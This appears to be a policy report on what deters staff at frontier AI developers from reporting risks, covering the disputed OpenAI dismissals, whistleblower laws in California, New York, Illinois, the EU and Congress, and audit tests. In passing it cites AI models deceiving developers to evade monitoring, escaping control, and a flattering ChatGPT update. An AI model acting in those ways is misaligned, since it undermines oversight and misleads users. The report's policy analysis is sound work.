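| Korbak | Communicating with METR in the wrong way and through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason for the dismissals |
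| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | All three broke its policies more than once, and not only in dealings with an outside evaluator |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

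The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak says the company put nothing in writing, and Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI says its investigation found that the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, and strongly endorsed the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors and preserving an open safety culture.

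The true reason is still disputed. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, possibly for legal or privacy reasons. Both accounts could be partly right, since an employee doing honest safety work can still break a rule about messaging apps, and a company can enforce such a rule more readily against someone it finds troublesome.

### Why a dismissal can silence other people

The three researchers warned OpenAI about a chilling effect, in which staff may stay silent because they have seen what happened to a colleague or fear breaking a rule. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

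Colleagues can see that three people criticised the company and then lost their jobs, but they can't see the messages or the investigation file. An engineer who thinks OpenAI's account is 80% likely to be true still sees a one in five chance that people lose their jobs for criticising the company. That may be far more risk than the engineer would accept to report a doubtful test result.

Vague reasons make the problem worse. If OpenAI had said which messages broke which rule, staff could avoid sending similar ones and otherwise carry on. Without that information, a cautious employee might avoid everything the three were known for, including arguing about auditors' access and sharing drafts with outside experts. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced on the blog thezvi, the researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

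A company's search for leaks can frighten employees who have leaked nothing. AIWI summarises a February 2026 report, based on anonymous sources, that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team reportedly compared news articles containing leaked information with this material to identify employees who had known the details. A company has good reason to look for leaks, but an employee may wonder whether the same tool could identify the author of an anonymous safety report.

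OpenAI's staff had also seen a similar dispute before. After a hacker broke into the company's internal messaging system in 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets (The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024). OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputes this, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). Employees who can't see the evidence are likely to see a pattern in two such cases, though OpenAI may have had good grounds both times.

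There is little direct evidence of how many people the 2026 dismissals silenced. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, but he is a party to the dispute and the colleagues are anonymous. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers recall that before October they could disagree openly and that OpenAI encouraged them to consult outside experts. If they are right, the dismissals damaged a practice of open disagreement and outside consultation that had been working fairly well.

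The argument has since moved to what employees can tell auditors. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, compares the terms with Altman's September pledge to give assessors the same access as employees. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to.

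One of the four, Apollo Research, may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse. But an employee who hopes to expose a problem by telling Apollo can't be sure the public will hear the details. All three dismissed researchers consider the agreements a retreat from the pledge.

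### Competition and shortened testing

Competitive pressure is clearest in accounts of how OpenAI's managers received warnings about security. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation, draws on five anonymous people familiar with the matter. They said that even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, some employees warned leaders and the board that outsiders could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. For example, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects they didn't work on. Some of those who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

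Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, has made a similar argument under his own name. He wrote that AI leaders facing this much competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted systems. In August 2026, one of its executives moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. The move came more than three years after the first warnings and followed the Hugging Face incident, which may have prompted it more than the warnings did. Like the Challenger engineers, the employees who gave those warnings did report their concerns, but colleagues who saw nothing change may have kept quiet.

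Shorter testing can prevent a report at an earlier stage, because people have less time to notice a problem. In April 2025, insiders told journalists anonymously that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. According to AIWI's summary, an earlier model had a six-month testing window, and testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. A few days of testing could easily have missed them. The insiders also said OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models, not the versions it released. AIWI did not ask the companies in its collection to corroborate these accounts.

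A tight schedule may also discourage people who do notice a problem. An evaluator who has six months for testing can ask for another week without much fuss, but when testing takes five days, as in Mara's case, the same request may delay the launch, and everyone will know who caused the delay. This inference is plausible, but none of these accounts comes from someone who found a specific fault and kept quiet because of the deadline.

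Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on long-term AI risks, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were willing to delay releases until models met the company's safety bar, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). According to AIWI, xAI's whole safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. An employee there who wanted to report a risk would have had few specialists to take it to.

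Employees who own part of their company could also lose money if their report delayed a major release. In September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public. Nobody has shown that this financial motive stopped anyone from reporting a risk.

### Contractors and outside testers

There is much less evidence about contractors than about well-known researchers, even though tens of thousands of contractors have handled frontier models. AIWI's survey is open only to employees, so it won't fill much of this gap.

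In the clearest case, more than 30 current and former workers who labelled and rated data for xAI reported in September 2025 that its model, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. AIWI lists the case among its anonymous disclosures and doesn't separate employees from contractors. It also notes that xAI filed no reports in 2024 with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives them, while other AI companies filed 67,000 reports related to AI. xAI's own safety team had reportedly raised concerns about such material internally, and the company had not acted on them. The case is therefore stronger evidence that raising concerns internally was futile than that workers stayed silent. It can't show how many others saw the material and told nobody.

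OpenAI's code of conduct requires its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers, as US senators noted in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz. The senators asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself. Even with such a channel, a data labeler would be reporting to a supplier that depends on OpenAI for business.

Outside testers have more standing than data workers, but they also agree to secrecy. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share from an earlier pilot assessment. Transluce, another of the four assessors that signed in November, may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These terms protect trade secrets and don't stop a tester from reporting a problem to OpenAI, but they limit what the tester can do if OpenAI ignores the report.

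### Staff who speak openly

Many people at AI developers criticise their employers, and some do so publicly. Shortly before OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni, who also worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone.

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the letter calling for slower development. Wang put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of staff at frontier developers. That is a large share for a public letter asking for limits on the signatories' own industry.

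Open criticism grew in September, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning. A New York Times report, republished by the Irish Times, described employees at several companies discussing his posts in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six of the dozen employees interviewed said that some workers were urging executives to pause development. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind voiced alarm publicly under their own names. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

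Staff also use internal routes. AIWI studied six named whistleblowers at AI and large technology companies and found that all six had tried internal channels first. One still works for the company concerned. AIWI chose its published cases from more than 70, and, like Beri and Baker's sample, these cases include nobody who stayed silent.

All this makes it hard to argue that AI developers have silenced their staff, but it is much weaker evidence that staff report specific faults. Saying that AI might kill everyone reveals no confidential information and accuses no particular colleague. By September 2026 it was barely disloyal, since the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also backed a slower pace. A petition also spreads the risk among more than a thousand people.

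Mara's report, by contrast, would identify one test, a manager who approved it and a release that might be delayed. Only three people could have written such a report. She could sign the July letter with little hesitation and still say nothing about the 80 refusals.

Public criticism and internal reporting also involve different fears. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had long held back for fear of seeming too alarmist or extreme. Once hundreds of colleagues say the same thing, there is less reason for that fear, but an employee may be just as afraid of annoying a manager or breaking a confidentiality rule. Public criticism could increase while internal reporting declines, if people turn to open letters because they have given up on their company's own channels.

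## Laws that protect people who report AI risks

Whether a company can lawfully dismiss an employee for reporting a risk depends on the employee's job, where they work, whom they tell and whether the practice they report is illegal. The last condition is the biggest problem, because most whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, and many of the worst AI risks involve no lawbreaking.

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company whose tests show that its model gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon, after a little effort to get round its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway. If the release breaks no rule, California's main whistleblower statute doesn't protect an employee who warns the government.

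Lawmakers have started to protect people who report AI risks, but the laws differ. To compare a company's practice with its legal duties, an auditor needs to know whom each law protects, which disclosures it covers, who can receive them, what the employer must provide, and what remedy is available for retaliation.

### California

Most people who work on frontier models are in California, where two laws protect whistleblowers. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code is older and applies to every industry.

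| | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's transparency rules for frontier AI | A breach of any federal, state or local law or regulation |
| To whom | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A government agency, a manager, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
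| What the employer must provide | Notice of these rights, plus an anonymous channel if annual revenue is above $500 million | A posted notice of employees' rights, with the Attorney General's hotline number |
| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees, on top of remedies under other laws | Damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 |

Under both laws, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is right.

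SB 53 protects a small group of employees, those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An evaluator like Mara is responsible for that kind of risk and a recruiter is not, but many jobs fall in between. An engineer who builds the filters that block dangerous answers could count as "addressing" the risk, and so could someone who guards the files that make up the model. Employees who aren't sure whether the law protects them may assume that it doesn't. The company has to notify everyone covered, so its list of recipients shows whom it considers covered.

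The definition excludes contractors. An earlier draft of the bill would have protected them, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection.

The danger must also be very large. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

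- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI, writing about the earlier draft, imagined a model that gives excellent advice on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. The final law would also exclude that model, however many people the explosives might kill, because conventional explosives aren't among the listed weapons. The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 probably wouldn't have qualified either, because any harm it did was spread over many separate conversations.

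Employees can get legal protection more easily for reporting a violation of the law than for reporting a danger. SB 53 requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that breaks its own framework therefore breaks state law, and any of its employees in California can report that under section 1102.5. SB 53 explicitly preserves this right.

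This helps in Mara's original case. If her company relied on the faulty 33% to release the model without the extra safeguards, she would have reasonable cause to think that it had broken its framework. If the company published the 33% after she had explained the fault, it would struggle to argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A product engineer who had come across the same transcripts would also have protection, though not under SB 53 itself.

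But the engineer's protection then depends on what the company chose to promise. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned the state that protecting people only when they report breaches of company policy would give companies a reason to adopt weaker policies. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by making a framework compulsory and by protecting safety staff who report a danger even when nothing has been breached. The problem remains for everyone else, because a vague framework is hard to breach.

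SB 53's list of protected recipients leaves out journalists, outside researchers and external auditors. A human resources officer may not qualify either, because a colleague who receives a report must also be a covered employee. An evaluator who describes a danger only to an auditor therefore can't count on SB 53 for protection. Conversations with outside safety organisations were part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

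Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. Each month, the company must tell the person who reported how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. A simple web form won't meet these requirements unless the company can reply to employees without knowing their names.

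The monthly update addresses the worry that reporting is futile, and the quarterly one makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still credits the law for its secure channel and its notices to staff. However, SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so Mara's company could release the model on schedule, send her the first update three weeks later and still comply.

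Few employees would notice that the anonymous channel has a lower standard than the ban on retaliation. The channel is open to a covered employee who believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, whereas the ban protects only those with reasonable cause for that belief. An honest employee with poor evidence could therefore use the channel correctly and still lose a retaliation case.

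A company can notify employees of their rights by displaying a notice in its workplaces at all times, telling new staff about the rights and periodically reminding remote workers. Alternatively, it can write to each covered employee at least once a year and obtain an acknowledgement.

Suppose Mara's company dismisses her a month after her report and says she mishandled a confidential file. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can issue a temporary order before deciding the case if there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated. When it does, it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal.

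SB 53's fines of up to $1 million apply to large developers that break their own frameworks, mislead the public or fail to report incidents. The fines do not cover retaliation or failure to provide an internal reporting channel, so enforcing those duties depends largely on employees who are willing to sue. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of reports from covered employees. This will be the first official count, but a low number could mean either that staff had few concerns or that they were reluctant to report them.

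### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes safety duties on frontier developers but has no whistleblower protections. Workers there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to all industries. It protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report lawbreaking by their employer, or a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can tell a supervisor or a public body, but must usually try to alert the employer first. The employer has to post a notice of these rights but doesn't have to offer an anonymous reporting channel. A worker who suffers retaliation can seek reinstatement, lost pay and, in bad cases, punitive damages.

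New York protects workers who report a danger, even if it threatens fewer than 50 people and the worker is not on a safety team. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls New York the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking.

Illinois is another exception. Its general Whistleblower Act protects workers who report a danger that breaks no law, so they don't need the state's frontier safety law for this. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Act covers any employee who believes in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Employees can report this to a supervisor or a government agency, and can sue for reinstatement, lost pay and damages. The Act doesn't require an anonymous channel.

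An evaluator who moved from San Francisco to a New York office could therefore report a wider range of dangers, but would lose the right to an anonymous channel and monthly updates.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act.

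The Directive protects far more people than any of the American laws. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, trainees, shareholders, directors and self-employed contractors, as well as people who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report.

To be protected in Europe, people who report AI risks must have reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a true breach. A breach can be something unlawful or something that defeats the purpose of the rules, so a company can commit one while following the rules' wording. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society. A danger may therefore count as a breach in Europe even if it violates no American law.

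A worker can report to the employer or go directly to a public authority. Workers who disclose publicly are protected in fewer cases, including when the public is in imminent danger. Companies with at least 50 workers must run a confidential reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Each country decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports. Remedies also vary by country, but in all of them an employer that punishes someone after a report must prove it had other, justified grounds.

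The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously, and the office can send them questions and updates through an encrypted inbox.

A researcher in San Francisco can also use the tool, but may not be protected from an American employer. The Directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so European courts may be unable to help a researcher who has no job in Europe.

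The EU also has a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A measure in that chapter commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and gives examples of the signs:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
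- Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
- Staff who assess and reduce risks have enough independence, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use the internal channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
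- The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for instance on its website.
- The company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

These signs are examples, so a company can lack one without necessarily breaking the Code. They are unusually useful to an auditor because several describe what staff know and do. For example, a company could meet every notice requirement in SB 53 and still lack the fourth sign if its staff deleted the emails without reading them.

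The last sign covers information about any systemic risk, even without a breach. But a worker can't go to court over it, because it is a company's commitment under a voluntary code.

### Federal law

In the United States, Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time and has passed no general law covering them. Federal law protects a railway worker who reports a hazardous safety condition in good faith, and a government employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to the public. An evaluator at a private AI company who reports an equally serious danger generally has neither protection.

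Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as an example. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told a government body.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The protection would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, members and committees of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem.

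The bill would not require employers to provide a reporting channel, updates or notice to staff, but its remedies are strong. A worker would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An employer couldn't use a contract to remove these rights or to force the worker into arbitration first.

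In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but identify several weaknesses. The most serious is probably the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". A worker would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could point to almost any response in its defence. The phrase also suits internal reports poorly, because if a worker told her manager about a danger on the day she found it, the company would not yet have had a chance to respond. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase.

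They also point out that the bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law. An employee who reported that a developer had broken its safety framework, in violation of SB 53, would get no federal protection unless the report also revealed a danger or a security weakness. The bill doesn't mention equity, although unvested shares can make up a large part of a senior employee's pay and courts disagree about whether workers can recover them. It also has no rule like the Securities and Exchange Commission's against contracts that impede disclosure.

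The bill would also not fully protect outside evaluators. It defines an employer as whoever pays the worker, so it would not stop a developer from punishing a researcher employed by an independent testing organisation, for instance by withdrawing access to its models.

Supporters have tried several ways to pass the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September. That procedure is quick, but a single senator can stop it by objecting, as KUNC's *Senate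 leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains in covering the bills that failed before the election.

The bill was still pending in November. The defence bill might carry the amendment, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the defence bill's future uncertain. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

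Congress could also weaken the protections that states already provide. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws governing how companies develop models, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. They later split the draft into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which would create a national standard for transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

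The FRONTIER Act's effect on whistleblowers would depend on its wording. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but would preserve laws that apply generally, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Section 1102.5 is a general law, so it should survive. It also covers breaches of federal law, so a California employee could use it to report a developer that had broken the new national rules.

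SB 53 is more vulnerable to federal law. Its ban on retaliation isn't clearly a rule about transparency, auditing or incident reporting. But half of what it protects is reporting breaches of California's transparency rules, and there would be much less reason to make those reports if federal law replaced the rules. SB 53 also does not apply wherever federal law overrides it.

This threat has receded since the election. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

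### Three workers report the same practice

Suppose a developer regularly makes small updates to a released model without repeating its biological-weapons tests. The developer's published framework requires those tests only before a new model's first release, and the developer has described the practice accurately, so it breaks no American law. Three people notice that the latest update makes the model much more helpful for growing a dangerous virus. Mara works on the safety team, Owen is a product team employee who builds features for the app, and Ines is a freelancer who rates the model's answers and is paid by a data-labelling supplier.

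Each person tells a supervisor and then the appropriate public authority, and loses their work as a result. The table shows whether each law would protect them if they worked where it applies.

| | Mara, safety team | Owen, product team | Ines, supplier's contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if she reasonably believes the danger is catastrophic | No, unless his job includes addressing such risks | No |
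| California, section 1102.5 | No | No | No |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Federal law today | No | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Probably | Probably | Partly |

If Mara and Owen sent the same email to California's Attorney General, the law would protect only Mara. Section 1102.5 would protect Owen if he reasonably but wrongly believed the practice was illegal, but it doesn't because he knows the practice is legal.

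Ines has the weakest position under almost every American law. New York protects independent contractors and Illinois protects employees, but both states' laws apply only when the dangerous practice is the employer's own. The supplier pays Ines, while the developer decides when to test the model, so these laws may not cover her. In New York, she could argue that she works for the developer's business, but a court might not agree.

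The federal bill would partly protect her by forbidding the supplier to drop her for telling a regulator or a member of Congress about the danger. It would not stop the developer, which doesn't pay her, from asking the supplier to take her off the project. It would protect her internal reports only if she made them to someone at the supplier, who may know nothing about biological risk and can't change the developer's tests. The bill would not cover her if she emailed the developer's safety team, the people most able to fix the problem.

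The EU's rules are the only ones likely to protect all three workers. Protection isn't certain because the workers would need reasonable grounds to believe that skipping the tests breached the developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. That seems a fair reading of the duty, but Article 87 has applied for only a few months.

### The trade-secret objection

AI companies have a serious reason to resist very broad protection. As the Institute for Law & AI describes the objection, if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's employee and obtain the rival's model or training methods by presenting the disclosure as whistleblowing. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

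The trade-secret objection is weak for internal reports. When Mara tells her company's safety officer about the 80 refusals, no secret leaves the company. The developer can restrict who reads her report, but protecting trade secrets is not a reason to punish her for making it.

Reports to the government carry some risk of a leak. Bullock and Arnold propose a secure government hotline or office to receive them, which would reassure companies and make it more likely that someone competent reads the reports. California's SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to strongly consider any risk to trade secrets before they pass a report to another part of government.

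Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover reports of dangers that appear lawful. If Mara sent the Attorney General her company's test results to show that the untested updates were dangerous, SB 53 could protect her from dismissal, but she couldn't rely on the federal immunity if the company sued her for revealing secrets. She could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, or reduce the risk by describing the danger without including the confidential files. The EU's Directive handles this more simply by treating the disclosure of a trade secret as lawful if the report meets the Directive's conditions.

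The objection is strongest against public disclosure, because nobody can take back a secret once a newspaper has printed it. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects people who go to the press. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the federal bill's protection to public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. An employee could often give such a warning without technical detail. For example, the public doesn't need to see the test questions to understand that a company has stopped repeating its biological-weapons tests.

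## Which deterrents an auditor can test, and with what access

With a little cooperation, an auditor could quickly check whether a developer sends its staff the notices that SB 53 requires, but would need much longer to find out whether the staff believe them.

Auditors can check contracts and reporting channels directly, by reading exit agreements for clauses that forbid criticism of the company and by submitting a test report to see whether it gets an answer. They have to infer from what people say and do whether staff are afraid or think reporting is pointless, and a frightened employee has good reason to tell them that nothing is wrong. Competition is easy to observe, but its effect on whether staff speak up is hard to isolate. An auditor might see that a rival released a model in March and that the company then cut its own testing from four weeks to one, and still be unable to show that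 this kept anyone quiet.

### Three levels of access

An auditor with only public information can use the company's published policies, court filings, press reports and whatever former staff are willing to say. Most outside assessments of AI developers still rely on public information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Such an auditor can show that a company has published no whistleblowing policy, or that its policy leaves out contractors. But the auditor usually can't see the contracts that staff sign, and outsiders learned of OpenAI's exit terms only through journalists.

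With limited cooperation, the company also hands over internal policies and contract templates, and arranges interviews with staff it chooses. That choice can bias the interviews even if nobody means to hide anything. If an auditor asked for five people from Mara's team, her manager would naturally suggest people who explain things well and get on with management.

With deep access, the auditor reads records such as the log of reports, release decisions and performance reviews, and decides whom to interview. The auditor can then compare what staff say with what happened to them.

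Readers need to know how much access the auditor had for each finding. "No evidence of retaliation" could mean that the auditor followed the careers of everyone who had filed a report, or only that the auditor searched newspapers and found nothing.

### A test for each deterrent

The table gives the lowest level of access at which each test is worth running.

| Deterrent | Observable sign | Test | Access needed | Main way it misleads |
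|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | A clause that forbids criticism or restricts reports to outsiders | Read employment, exit and equity agreements | Limited | The company supplies its current template, while older agreements still bind people |
| A channel that doesn't work | Reports that get no answer or reach the person they accuse | Send a test report and follow it | Limited | The people who handle reports recognise the test |
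| Not knowing what to report or where | Wrong answers about what counts and whom to tell | Ask staff to judge example cases and name a channel | Limited | The company briefs the people it has chosen |
| Fear of retaliation | Poor reviews, lost projects or departures after a report | Compare people who reported with similar colleagues, and interview both in private | Deep | Frightened staff deny being afraid, and too few people have reported for a fair comparison |
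| Futility | Reports closed with no action or reply | Trace reports to a decision, and ask the people who filed them what they heard | Deep | A sound decision to reject a report can look like neglect |
| Social cost | Staff report technical faults but not colleagues' conduct | Ask about the same fault when a stranger or a teammate caused it | Limited | People describe what they think they ought to do |
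| Time pressure | Shortened tests, and few reports before a launch | Compare the dates of reports with the release schedule | Deep | Rushed work produces more faults, so reports can rise while a smaller share of faults gets reported |
| Chilling effect | Fewer reports or questions after a dismissal | Compare the months before and after it | Deep | Staff may have moved their concerns to unrecorded conversations |
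| Contractors' dependence on the developer | No route to the developer except through the supplier | Read supplier contracts, and interview workers without the supplier present | Deep, including at the supplier | The supplier picks or coaches the workers |
| Competition | Earlier launch dates or overruled warnings after a rival's release | Compare release decisions with rivals' launches | Public for dates, deep for reasons | It reveals pressure on managers without showing that anyone kept quiet |

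Contracts and channels are a sensible place to start because they are easy to check and a problem found there doesn't need to be confirmed by interviews. If an exit agreement threatens people's equity, the auditor has found a deterrent, even if every interviewee says they never noticed the clause. The auditor learns much less from finding no problems, since people can be afraid of their managers at a company with faultless contracts.

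Many of the other signs are as ambiguous as an empty log, but an auditor can narrow down the causes by combining tests. If most staff at Mara's company can name the right channel and recognise her scoring problem as something to report, but few say they would report it, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. If many more say they would report it under a guarantee of anonymity, the obstacle is probably fear or worry about colleagues' disapproval. If the guarantee makes no difference, a belief that reporting is futile or a lack of time becomes more likely, although staff may not believe the guarantee.

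The effect of competition is harder to isolate. An auditor could compare launches that had a rival close behind with launches that didn't, but companies may rush most on their most important models, which have more staff and more faults to find. There are also few launches to compare, since Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, or about three a year. The auditor may be able to establish only that competition shortened the tests, and that some staff say they held back from reporting as a result.

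### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The level tells readers how much confidence an audit deserves and which kinds of error it could have missed. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they should be able to detect a company that is actively trying to deceive them. The entries below cover only the parts that bear on staff and reporting:

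| Level | Duration | Interviews and records | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, written statements from the company, interviews with key staff about governance and reporting lines | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams; information on past incidents; escalation logs and records of decisions | $1 million or more |
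| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Interviews with any relevant staff; continuous access to internal communications about safety and security; a review of safety culture | Several million dollars a year |
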